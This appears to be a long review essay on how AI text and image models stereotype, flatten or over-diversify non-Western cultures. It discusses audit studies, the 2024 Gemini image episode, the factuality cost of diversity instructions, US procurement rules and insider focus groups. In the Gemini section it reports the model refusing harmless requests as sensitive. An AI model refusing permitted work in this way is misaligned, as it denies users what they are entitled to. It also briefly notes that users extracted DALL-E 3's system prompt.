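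Other stories more openly mix praise for a character with the shortcomings of the character's country. Karim, a patient and trustworthy salesman, wins over a shopkeeper in a Kabul market where "insurance was a foreign concept to many". A Libyan woman sells her family's olive grove so that a friend can escape the country's unrest and study medicine abroad. Both characters are admirable and make decisions, so these stories give them more active roles than the Guatemalan girl has in hers. But the stories still portray their countries as lacking things. By comparison, a story about a developer in Prague shows him fixing code and chatting over coffee.

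The phrase analysis is only suggestive. It identifies phrases that differ between the two sets of stories but doesn't show how common they are, and the researchers chose the examples themselves. They interpret the distinctive phrases as signs of "primitiveness". That seems fair for the line about insurance but less so for "mango tree", since mangoes grow in much of the Global Majority and a writer in Accra might mention one too. The lack of exams is stronger evidence, because the school scenarios were the same for every country.

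### Debates that need an opponent of reform

*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* found that models usually gave Arabs the conservative side in debates about women's rights. It also covered terrorism, religion and "backwardness", using 8,400 prompts in seven languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. For each prompt, the model had to pick two groups from a list of five (Westerners, Arabs, Indians, South Asians and Africans) and write a debate between an expert from each, with one arguing for reform and the other against it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek and Llama 3 answered every prompt three times, with the list in random order.

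A model with no preference would assign each group to each side about 20 per cent of the time. In the English debates on terrorism, the four models assigned Arabs to the side that rejected peace efforts between 89.3 and 99.5 per cent of the time. They almost never assigned Westerners to the negative side on any subject. They also almost never assigned South Asians, listed separately from Indians, to either side, so they seem to have used the most familiar contrast each time.

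The models differed more in which group they portrayed as backward. GPT-4o portrayed Africans this way in 58.4 per cent of the English debates, while Claude did so in 8.5 per cent and portrayed Arabs this way in 61.5 per cent. A single average across the models would hide that the group portrayed as backward depends on which chatbot a user chooses.

The paper claims that bias grows sharply in languages with little text online. Its results for Nigerian Pidgin largely support this. Africans' share of the backward side rose to 77.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 72.2 per cent with DeepSeek, and also rose with Llama, but not with Claude. In Swahili, however, it rose for two models and fell for two, including GPT-4o, where it fell to 42.3 per cent. GPT-4o also gave Africans the peacemaker's side more often than Westerners in the Swahili debates on terrorism. Writing in an African language can therefore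 lead models to place Africans on either side of the argument, but the paper's summary mentions only one.

A more basic problem is that the prompt called the opponent of reform the "stereotyped-region expert" and told the model to name a "stereotyped group". A model with no bias against Arabs might well give the same answer if asked which group people stereotype as violent. The researchers reply that the preferences are far above 20 per cent, that the speeches go into culturally specific detail, and that the target changes with the language. But well-known stereotypes are also lopsided and detailed, and differ between language communities. The researchers recommend repeating the test with neutral labels such as "Expert A" and "Expert B". Until someone does, the results show that tuned models will readily write a hostile portrayal when a prompt calls for one, and which groups they will choose,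 but not how often they would do this unprompted.

### Less schooling and lower incomes

In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Giskard AI, used a gentler prompt. They asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income or an origin in South or Central America, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model filled in the rest. Three language models then read each of the roughly 650,000 stories and recorded the character's education, job, religion and other traits.

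The researchers looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as they would if they were unrelated. If 10 per cent of all characters have little schooling but 24 per cent of those from one region do, the ratio, known as the lift, is 2.4. Each link also had to be statistically significant. The researchers then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate whether each link reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median rater agreed.

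Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links, along with about 200 harmless ones, such as the link between farming and rural life. If anything, models that users rank more highly produced slightly more harmful links. Yet Claude Opus scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of bias, so a model can evidently learn to reject stereotypes in such a test and still write them into stories.

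Most of the harmful links concern class, age, sexuality or employment, but roughly one in eight involves a region of the world. In 14 of the 23 models, characters from South or Central America were disproportionately likely to have only a basic education. The same was true of characters from Oceania, a category that includes both Australia and Fiji, in four models. In three models, low-income characters came disproportionately from sub-Saharan Africa.

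The links rated harmful also include some that involve respected jobs. Le Jeune and colleagues found that healthcare workers came disproportionately from sub-Saharan Africa in six models, and scientists and engineers from southern Asia in four. British raters considered both links harmful, although neither is an insult. The 20 to 45 harmful links therefore include positive stereotypes as well as deficit portrayals.

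The links also measure how often characteristics appear together, not the tone of the portrayal. A story about a Bolivian woman who left school at twelve and now runs a thriving business would still count towards the link between Latin America and little schooling. A link rated harmful can also be true, since people with low incomes do often have less education. The objection is that a model reinforces the pattern by repeating it.

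The 23 models also rated the same links. Compared with the human raters, they underestimated harm for education, income, religion and immigration, and overestimated it for gender. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that alignment training has concentrated on gender, which is plausible, though they didn't compare models before and after tuning. If they are right, a stereotype about Pacific islanders' schooling could survive because nobody wrote a rule or a test for it.

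In a smaller experiment, the researchers found that adding a line to the prompt to encourage diverse and inclusive characters did no better than adding nothing, but a line forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the harmful links. This may be because a model can satisfy a request for diversity by choosing a character from Fiji without changing how it portrays people from Fiji.

There is little evidence about the cultures with the least text online. The ten languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia, and the regions are as broad as "sub-Saharan Africa". British raters may also miss an insult that a Fijian reader would notice at once.

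### Cities described without their culture

For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had PaLM, a large Google model, describe 50 cities, and paid raters in India to mark the themes in each of 2,500 descriptions. The raters found culture in 21.42 per cent of the descriptions of African cities, significantly less often than for Europe, North America or Latin America. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest culture scores were in Africa or Asia. These results don't show contempt, but they also count against the idea that models habitually call poorly documented places culturally rich.

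Even PaLM's 21.42 per cent is low given the prompts. One of the five explicitly asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture, and it produced a fifth of all the descriptions. If PaLM had followed that instruction every time, it would have reached 20 per cent without counting any descriptions from the other four prompts.

African cities scored higher on the economy theme than those of any other continent, at 19.96 per cent. This isn't necessarily a deficit portrayal, because the theme covered business and growth as well as poverty. One description says Lagos generates much of Nigeria's GDP, but wrongly calls it the capital, which is Abuja. Other examples are plainly negative. When asked about Mogadishu, PaLM immediately brought up the civil war. It described Riyadh as "a beautiful city" that suffers from oppressive laws.

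We can learn little about safety tuning from these results, because PaLM was a pre-trained model and Qadri and colleagues don't describe it as safety-tuned. They placed a sample conversation before each question, in which a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant avoids a stereotype about nurses, so this was roughly a base model with instructions to behave well. Raters judged its answers in December 2022, and the absence of gushing is compatible with the idea that later tuning introduced the "vibrant culture" cliché. Giving a tuned version of PaLM the same prompts would have tested that idea directly.

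In a second study, Qadri and colleagues asked a public service built on PaLM 2, with its default safety filters, for travel advice. They used prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" None of the 280 answers, which covered seven interests, recommended a city in West, East or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, or the Pacific islands of Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia. Southern European cities appeared in 48.9 per cent of answers.

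The model's suggestions also depended on the traveller's interests. Southern Asian cities came up mainly for spiritual journeys, with Varanasi accounting for 68 per cent of the region's mentions, and African cities mainly for travellers who wanted "authentic places". This praise is narrow, and these places received it mainly when the traveller was looking for something exotic. A sentiment score would not show that the model leaves cities out, because a city it never mentions has no score.

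### Why the same model both praises and diminishes

GPT-4 wrote both the proud, heritage-filled self-descriptions that Cheng and colleagues collected and the story about the Guatemalan clinic. These findings are compatible because the tasks differed. When the prompt is an open-ended request to describe someone, weakness appears only if the model adds it. A scenario with a doctor and a patient already includes weakness, so the model only has to assign it to a character.

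A tuned model might describe the people of the highland town as proud weavers. If asked for a story about a visiting American surgeon, it might make one of the weavers the patient. If the prompt put a local headmistress in charge, the model might make her wise and softly spoken but give her school no electricity. That story would combine praise with deficit, as the stories from Kabul and Ethiopia do. All three portrayals could come from the same few associations.

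Preference training of the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT is poorly suited to catching a model that portrays Guatemalans mostly as patients. A rater comparing several answers to one prompt may see a moving story about an American doctor treating a Guatemalan girl with heart disease and have no reason to mark it down, since such cases do occur. The fault appears only when one counts the roles across thousands of stories. Rules against denigrating a group don't cover it either, because the story makes no claim about Guatemalans in general.

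Hofmann and colleagues found hostility when the prompt only hinted at a group. Many of these stories state the nationality outright and use kind wording, so they don't fit well with the idea that tuning masks hostility or that it simply turns negative stereotypes positive. Tuning may have improved the tone without changing which characters need rescuing, but the untuned models may also have written fewer clinic stories, or far more brutal ones. None of these studies ran the same prompts on matching base and tuned models.

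## Diversity instructions in image generators and the 2024 Gemini case

As with the roles in the clinic stories, a skew in generated pictures is visible only across many pictures, such as when nearly every lawyer a system draws is a white man. Developers of image generators have tried to correct this by instructing the system to vary the people it draws. Google's attempt failed publicly in February 2024.

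### The default person

An image generator has to give every figure some apparent age, sex and skin colour, even when the user asks only for "a lawyer". DALL-E 2, which OpenAI began previewing in April 2022, mostly drew lawyers as white men and flight attendants as women. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, OpenAI published both examples in a document about the model's risks.

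Part of the skew came from OpenAI's own safety work. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data, and that it had to correct for this. The likely reason, according to OpenAI's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), is that women appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual images that the filters caught.

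Image generators differ in the kind of person they depict by default. When OpenAI let a small group try an early version of DALL-E 3, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. The system card also mentions a general tendency towards a Western point of view. This tendency is more relevant to poorly digitised cultures than skin colour is, but the card gives no figures for it.

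Stanford HAI's policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports stereotypes in images whether or not the prompt mentions a group. Diversity instructions are mainly for prompts that don't mention one, but the sombreros and pharaohs' headcloths that Ghosh and colleagues found appeared when the prompt named a nationality.

### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest intervention adds demographic terms to the user's prompt, a form of the prompt rewriting that Urman and colleagues studied. The system changes one user's "a firefighter" to "a Black woman firefighter" and the next user's to "an Asian man firefighter".

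OpenAI introduced a similar technique for DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022). The company's announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, says the technique operated "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, but does not explain what the technique was. Some users suspected that hidden text was being added to their prompts, partly because legible words they hadn't typed appeared in their pictures. An OpenAI spokesperson then told *New Scientist* that the company was modifying prompts, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

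OpenAI's evidence of success was that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The company didn't publish the rates before and after, but the first can't have exceeded about 8 per cent, since the second can't have exceeded 100 per cent. These users must therefore have seen very little diversity in the old pictures. But the measure covered only variety, so pictures of firefighters from diverse backgrounds would have counted as a success even if they wore the wrong country's uniform.

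Developers can also tune a model to produce a range of people without adding words to the prompt. Outsiders can read an added phrase, if the developer shows it, and rerun the prompt without it. Tuning adds no text to read, so they can detect its effects only by testing the model with the right prompts.

In DALL-E 3, released through ChatGPT in October 2023, GPT-4 rewrites users' prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so that the new prompts would describe more varied people. On an internal test of how well the rewriting matched OpenAI's aims, the untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. When a second model revised the rewritten prompts, the score rose to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 despite its lower score, because of trade-offs involving speed and user experience.

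The system card acknowledges side effects. Early versions added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. In one example, GPT-4 specified the ethnic background of a guitarist but not of the woman playing the violin beside him. When the guitarist was "Asian", the image model tended to draw an Asian violinist too, but "African" didn't affect the violinist in the same way. OpenAI also conceded that its mix of people might not match the population of "every, or even any" specific culture or region.

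Users could get DALL-E 3 to print its instructions, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* argues that they were probably genuine because different accounts got the same text. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes what the poster believed to be the rule for rewriting prompts. Under this rule, the people in a given occupation should not all be of one gender or race, and the system should use different descents "with EQUAL probability". OpenAI has not confirmed this text. If it is genuine, the rule would also apply to soldiers and popes, including in historical images where such variety would be inaccurate.

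### February 2024

Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard, began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, using the image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms, along with popes, Vikings and American Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. Others complained that Gemini refused to draw white people, although it would draw people of other races on request.

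Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, published the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular cultural or historical setting, should get what they asked for.

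He named two faults. The tuning meant to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...", which led to the images of soldiers. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and had started to treat harmless prompts as sensitive, which led to the refusals. Google promised extensive testing before it turned the feature back on. Six months later, in late August 2024, the company announced that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users writing in English.

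Raghavan's account is credible on the main point because he admits that Google caused the problem. It is less convincing where he mentions that hallucinations are a known weakness of language models. A hallucination is an unrequested error, but Google had asked for images showing a range of people, and the model produced them. The account also contains no test results, so we can't tell how often the images were wrong.

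Raghavan also does not explain what "tuned" means. Users and some journalists reported that Gemini was secretly adding words such as "diverse" to prompts, based largely on the chatbot's replies when people asked it. This is weak evidence, because chatbots can invent descriptions of how they work. OpenAI had already admitted rewriting prompts for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, so it is quite plausible that Google did too, but Raghavan's account neither confirms nor rules this out. The images of soldiers could also have resulted from the model's training.

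### Ideology, carelessness or a good idea badly applied

Many critics saw the pictures as ideological distortion, and they had a real case. Google said the range of people was deliberate. Users weren't told what had been done to their requests, and could easily have taken the pictures for the model's best guess about the past. Some pictures of a Viking are also more historically accurate than others, whatever one thinks about fairness in pictures of lawyers. And if the model mainly refused requests for pictures of white people, as users reported, a rule meant to stop favouritism was producing it.

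The pictures are some evidence against the stronger claim that Google knowingly sacrificed accuracy for a political goal, because hardly anyone who campaigns for diversity wants to see Black people in Nazi uniform. A critic can reply that Google's priorities decided what it tested, so its staff checked for too many white lawyers but not for Asian Nazi soldiers. That complaint seems fair, but it is more about negligence than intent.

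Fairness researchers tended to blame a crude rule that ignored context. Wan, Wu and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, call it a "one-for-all" method. This reading explains both the good and the bad results, since the same instruction that improves pictures of "a doctor" ruins pictures of "a doctor at the signing of the Declaration of Independence". The problem was also foreseeable, because OpenAI had published an account of its own trouble with excessive rewriting of prompts four months before Gemini's pictures appeared. Google may have some excuse in that it had only three weeks of public use to learn from, while OpenAI had a longer trial.

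The advice to "use context" is hard to follow because it requires knowledge of the groups involved. For example, an image generator needs information about Vikings to determine that a Viking shouldn't be Korean. Later researchers call this ability to tell when groups should be treated differently "difference awareness."

Defenders of varied defaults point out that a prompt such as "a teacher" has no neutral answer. Without a diversity instruction, the result depends on whichever pictures the developer happened to collect, and OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 could then produce very similar pictures repeatedly. Removing the instruction would still leave the developer influencing the result, through an earlier choice of training data that nobody defends as fair. On this view, Google should have fixed the historical prompts and kept varied results for generic prompts such as "football players".

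I find no good answer to the first half of this argument in the criticism of Gemini, but the second half depends on someone knowing what the varied default should be. OpenAI said in 2022 that it wanted its images to reflect the world's population. Showing a few broad ancestry groups in equal shares would not do that, and neither approach would suit a teacher in Nairobi who wants a picture of a classroom like hers.

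### What the instruction costs in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had disabled its ability to generate images of people, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

They first had GPT-4o list historical events from various periods and cultures, and groups of people who took part in them. For each group, a program retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used them to record which races or sexes were present and which were in the majority. This gave 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93 per cent correct.

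The image models drew each group first from a plain prompt and then with one of two diversity instructions from earlier research. One instruction added that the people should be "from diverse racial groups" or from diverse gender groups. A program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories and two sexes.

Suppose the record for a meeting lists only white delegates, but the picture shows white, Black and East Asian delegates. The picture is right about five of the seven categories, because it correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups. Its accuracy is 71 per cent, and it has two surplus groups. The table gives the averages for DALL-E 3, combining the two instructions and converting the surplus from percentages into numbers of groups.

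| DALL-E 3 | Racial categories right | Surplus racial groups per picture | Sexes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 1.3 | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 | 70.7% |
| Instruction, plus "Think step by step" | 63.9% | 1.6 | 70.9% |
| Instruction, plus facts recalled by a language model | 63.5% | 1.7 | 79.2% |
| Instruction, plus facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 | 78.4% |

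The instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points for both race and gender. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, by three to five points for race and about one point or less for gender.

Wan and colleagues' headline figure is a 181.66 per cent increase in how far the pictures depart from the true level of diversity, the average of a 57 per cent rise for race and a 307 per cent rise for gender. The gender figure is so large mainly because DALL-E 3's pictures were close to the true level before the instruction was added. One of the DALL-E 3 rows for gender is also identical to a Stable Diffusion row, which looks like a copying error. The other instruction gave much the same result, so the finding still holds, but the exact percentage isn't very meaningful.

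The diversity instruction made the images more racially diverse in 54.7 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8 per cent of those cases, with no measurable drop in the rest.

The plain prompts also did badly, with more than one surplus racial group per picture. FairFace may have caused some of these errors, since it only has to classify one white face as Latino to create a surplus group. The plain prompts may also have been rewritten before they reached the model. Wan and colleagues used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface, and in the forum post about ethnicity, a user complained that this interface rewrites prompts too. If so, a diversity instruction could reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

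### Looking up the facts first

The last two rows of the table show results for the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose. Before the image model runs, a language model identifies who took part in the event, either from its training or from Wikipedia passages, and adds this information to the prompt. With the Wikipedia version, DALL-E 3 was more accurate on race than with no diversity instruction, and about as accurate on gender.

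Simply telling the language model to think step by step helped much less with gender. In some cases the model correctly wrote that only men had taken part, but still followed the diversity instruction and described how to add women. For race, though, the method recovered most of the lost accuracy, which the paper's rather dismissive account of it doesn't make clear.

The Wikipedia version had an advantage in this test because it retrieved passages with the same search method that Wan and colleagues had used to build their answer key. It could therefore draw on much the same documents as the key. A fairer test would check the pictures against records from another source.

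The remedy can do little for a poorly digitised culture, because Wikipedia may have three sentences about the highland market town and nothing on who trades in its market. The test also covers only race and sex, so it could rate a picture of Egyptian engineers in pharaohs' headcloths as fully accurate.

### From Gemini to government contracts

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). At an AI summit that day, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, 2025). The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the examples to Gemini and Meta's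 image generator, Imagine.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should put historical accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. The order doesn't restrict what companies offer the public.

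The order opens by discussing pictures, but its binding terms cover models that respond in natural language. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' purchasing. In the guidance that followed on 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to apply the documentation requirements to image generators only "where practicable". He gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

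The guidance requires agencies to ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a model card, and for a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the system's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. This option could be the most useful part for anyone worried about hidden diversity rules, because a buyer who had read Gemini's instructions, if there were any, could have tested them by requesting images of Vikings. But Hickok (2026) objected in March that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

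Putting the principles into contracts has been difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, published a draft clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft still required contractors to make sure a model had been "developed and monitored" under the unbiased AI principles. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

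The GSA issued its clause on 28 September, to take effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes a much softer obligation, which requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

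The Pentagon took the opposite approach in October with guidance that writes both principles into standard contract language and gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. In November, Lyskawa (2026) warned in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly.

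These rules cover the developer's motives and the accuracy of factual answers, so they do little to protect a culture that outsiders have described badly. An image generator can copy an outsider's cliché without any partisan judgement by the developer. The clause about acknowledging uncertainty could help more, since a chatbot could say that it knows little about the highland town's festivals. An image generator can't do the same, because it has to show the people in some kind of clothing.

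### Who appears, and how they appear

Gemini's images of soldiers are a clear example of overcorrection. They provide no evidence about whether safety tuning makes a model overpraise foreign cultures, because the images contained no praise and their subjects were mostly Europeans and Americans.

The two failures also tend to occur with different prompts. OpenAI's 2022 technique applied only when the user hadn't specified race or gender, whereas exotic costume appears when the user has named a people. If a system treats "Sudanese" as specifying race, its diversity rule won't change a picture of a Sudanese shopper in robes. Changing who appears in a picture also doesn't determine what they are shown doing. In December 2025, critics accused a newer Google image generator of producing images of white saviours among African children.

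People noticed Gemini's mistakes quickly because almost everyone knows roughly what a German soldier looked like in 1943. Few people outside the highlands know what a highland trader looks like, so a similar mistake about the town could circulate for years without causing a scandal. The Gemini case is therefore a poor guide to how common such errors are for poorly digitised cultures.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for "traders at the highland market". If the system doesn't recognise the town, a diversity rule might make it show traders of six different descents. If it does recognise the town, it might give every trader the same embroidered shawl. Both pictures come from general rules, one about diversity and the other about highland dress, and a developer could tune either rule for months without learning anything about the market. Someone from the town would know who trades there,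 perhaps mostly highlanders in ordinary jackets, along with two families from the coast who sell dried fish.

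## What people from the depicted cultures say

Most audits rely on software or on the researchers' own reading, but a few teams have shown generated pictures to people from the cultures depicted and asked what they thought. These viewers may notice at a glance that the wrong people are trading in a market, or that nobody has worn a certain shawl for forty years. Their answers help show whether people are satisfied with flattering portrayals of their own culture. Like most of the audits, these studies can't show whether safety tuning caused the flattery.

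### Dusty streets and gaudy colours

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, recruited 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Each attended two 90-minute discussions with others who had chosen the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad media portrayals. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers used to build a set of 120. In the second discussion, each person looked at images for four or five of these prompts and commented on what the image generators, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, had got right and wrong.

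Many complaints were about depictions of poverty. A Pakistani participant said the generators had produced "a dusty street with a few rickshaws" for the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar". An Indian participant said the pictures of Mumbai reduced the city to poverty and congested spaces.

Participants also objected to exoticism, which the paper treats as a separate fault. One called the colours in a set of pictures about queer South Asia "gaudy", and another noticed that pictures of Western subjects had more varied palettes. A third disliked postcards of tribal women in heavy silver jewellery, which make South Asian women look "exotic and wondrous and magic". But the postcards were ordinary printed ones, and several of the paper's other examples of exoticism also come from existing media, so there is less evidence that these participants saw exoticism in the AI pictures than that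 they saw poverty.

Some pictures got cultural details wrong. A prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours the Bengali language, produced pictures with Hindi lettering. Pictures of the country's Liberation War showed men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. Such a picture could be warm, colourful and respectful, and most outsiders would not notice the error. The Indian groups also raised this problem, but less forcefully than the Pakistani and Bangladeshi groups.

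Seventeen of the 36 participants were academics, and the researchers had advertised on the mailing lists of South Asian studies programmes. One participant wondered whether a generator would render its subjects in an "Orientalist" way. People who have studied Said's argument are more likely to see what he described, so their agreement isn't independent support for his argument. But anyone who reads Bengali could have spotted the Hindi lettering without that training.

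### What people objected to in flattering pictures

For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with 25 Indians in late 2023. The participants wrote prompts, and the researchers ran them in Stable Diffusion on the spot, four pictures at a time. The researchers asked participants what they liked and disliked, and whether they would show a picture to a non-Indian as a good representation of their culture.

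The clearest case of a flattering picture was "Indian market", which came out in bright pink, neon blue and neon green. One participant found the stalls mostly plausible but the scene "too colorful". Another had seen markets decorated in the evenings, though never so brightly. When the groups discussed similar pictures of festivals, a participant from Kerala, in the south, said bright colours were rare at prominent festivals there. People objected fairly mildly to the pictures' inaccuracy and lack of variety. One said the idea of India as a colourful country was a stereotype they were "not a huge fan of".

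Clothing provoked much more anger. A picture of a woman in a handsome saree isn't insulting by itself, but the generator dressed women in sarees even when the prompt was "Indian people in Western attire" or "Indian women in Suits". One participant called this "so demeaning" and asked whether the system had any concept of women in shirts and trousers.

Participants' reactions to pictures of poverty followed the same pattern. The prompt "Indian woman" produced pictures of what participants took to be village women, which didn't trouble them much because most Indians live in the countryside. But they were offended when "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced almost the same result, since South Bombay is one of the richest districts in the country.

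The sarees had already troubled some participants when the prompt was only "Middle-class Indian family", whereas the village women at first had not. In both cases, people were frustrated that the generator kept to a stereotype after they had asked for something else. A rule that made the pictures more favourable would not address this complaint. Ghosh and colleagues define exoticism as the overrepresentation of certain features of a culture, often in place of accurate details. This is wider than the usual sense of a taste for the strange and colourful, since it covers poor villages as well as neon markets. They later applied the same definition to pictures of people from 13 countries doing everyday things.

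When the groups compared images of rich, middle-class and poor Indian families, the faces were much alike, but the rich and middle-class families smiled and wore gold jewellery and bright clothes, while the poor families frowned and wore dull colours. One participant asked why only the rich were celebrating. An average tone score for "Indian families" would have hidden this difference between classes.

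A flattering picture of a tradition can also be inaccurate. For "Indian dance" the generator drew dancers in the postures of Odissi, a classical form from eastern India. Odissi dancers wear their headgear near the back of the head, but the dancers in the picture wore ornaments above the forehead, with gold borders that suggested a southern form. One participant couldn't identify the ornaments and said the picture had "lost that specificity", though someone who had never seen Odissi would probably have called it beautiful.

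### Insiders who accept the picture or want a grander one

The participant who received an image of a dusty street in Peshawar said it should have shown the markets, the old frescoes and the woodwork from before independence. Another Pakistani participant complained that the generators showed only old-fashioned open markets and left out the upscale modern ones. A picture of carved balconies might please the first participant but seem to the second like one more view of the past. Both wanted a more favourable picture than the one they got, so tone mattered to them, but the first also named specific parts of the city's heritage that a cliché like "rich heritage" leaves out.

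Another Indian participant said that the villages of the Adivasi, India's Indigenous peoples, are "really clean and beautiful, even if there is poverty". The speaker offered this favourable generalisation to correct pictures that made them look dirty. It concerns peoples who are probably close to being poorly documented in digital form, but the paper doesn't identify the speaker as Adivasi.

Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and the pictures generated for "Daily life of a Dalit person" associated them with dirt and hardship. A Dalit academic wanted to see their songs and culture, and also how they "make a difference through their everyday acts". A picture of a smiling Dalit family in a clean house would be more positive, but it wouldn't show how Dalits make a difference.

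Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don't see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each participant chose 20 of 50 pictures of people who shared their nationality or gender, and ranked those 20 by how well they matched the participant's expectations. An Indian man from a city said the rural scenes made sense because most of the country is rural, but he had still hoped for one or two pictures closer to his own life.

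An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh found the 50 pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but none of them looked like her own people. "We're small but we're there," she said. She objected to the lack of variety, which more accurate pictures of the majority wouldn't fix. If the researchers had asked her only whether the pictures were true to Bangladesh, she might have rated them well.

Two of the interviews concern portrayals that somebody might have meant as compliments. An Egyptian woman said the generator seemed stuck thousands of years ago and portrayed her country "only in Pharaoh terms". Ancient Egypt is prestigious, but she still took the pictures as a failure to show the present country. A Venezuelan woman saw pictures of her countrywomen undressed or making flirtatious eyes, along with eight black squares where the software had censored its own output as indecent. The pictures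 insulted her by presenting Venezuelan women as attractive, and she was too angry to speak for the first few minutes.

The same paper also reports rankings by 133 online workers of pictures generated for the prompt "a person", with no country named. These rankings provide some evidence about defaults but almost none about how cultures are depicted. The picture that workers most often placed in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for similarity to the rest of the set, so the generator's most typical picture did not match the person the workers had in mind.

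Few, if any, of the quoted participants are delighted by a flattering cliché, even though two of the three teams asked directly what the images got right. But all three teams set out to document harm and chose which quotations to print. Participants who liked the images may have said less, or less that the teams thought worth printing.

### Why insiders disagree

If insiders disagree, a developer who asks more of them and averages their ratings loses the reasons for the disagreement. Suppose ten people from the highland town rate a picture of their market from 1 to 5, and every trader in the picture wears an embroidered shawl. Five give it a 5 because their grandmothers wove such shawls. The other five give it a 1. Among them, a teenager says nobody under sixty dresses like that, a weaver says the pattern belongs to the next valley, and a fish seller says the coastal families are missing.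 The average is 3, the same as if all ten had been indifferent. From that number alone, the developer could not tell whether to remove the shawls, correct their pattern or add the coastal families.

Qadri and others made roughly this case for "thick" evaluation in 2025. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of how people from several countries judge image generators, describes thick evaluation as putting qualitative understanding first and leaving room for emotional reactions that numbers can't express. Some of the study's participants feared that companies could rig a test of cultural sensitivity by relying too heavily on measurable scores.

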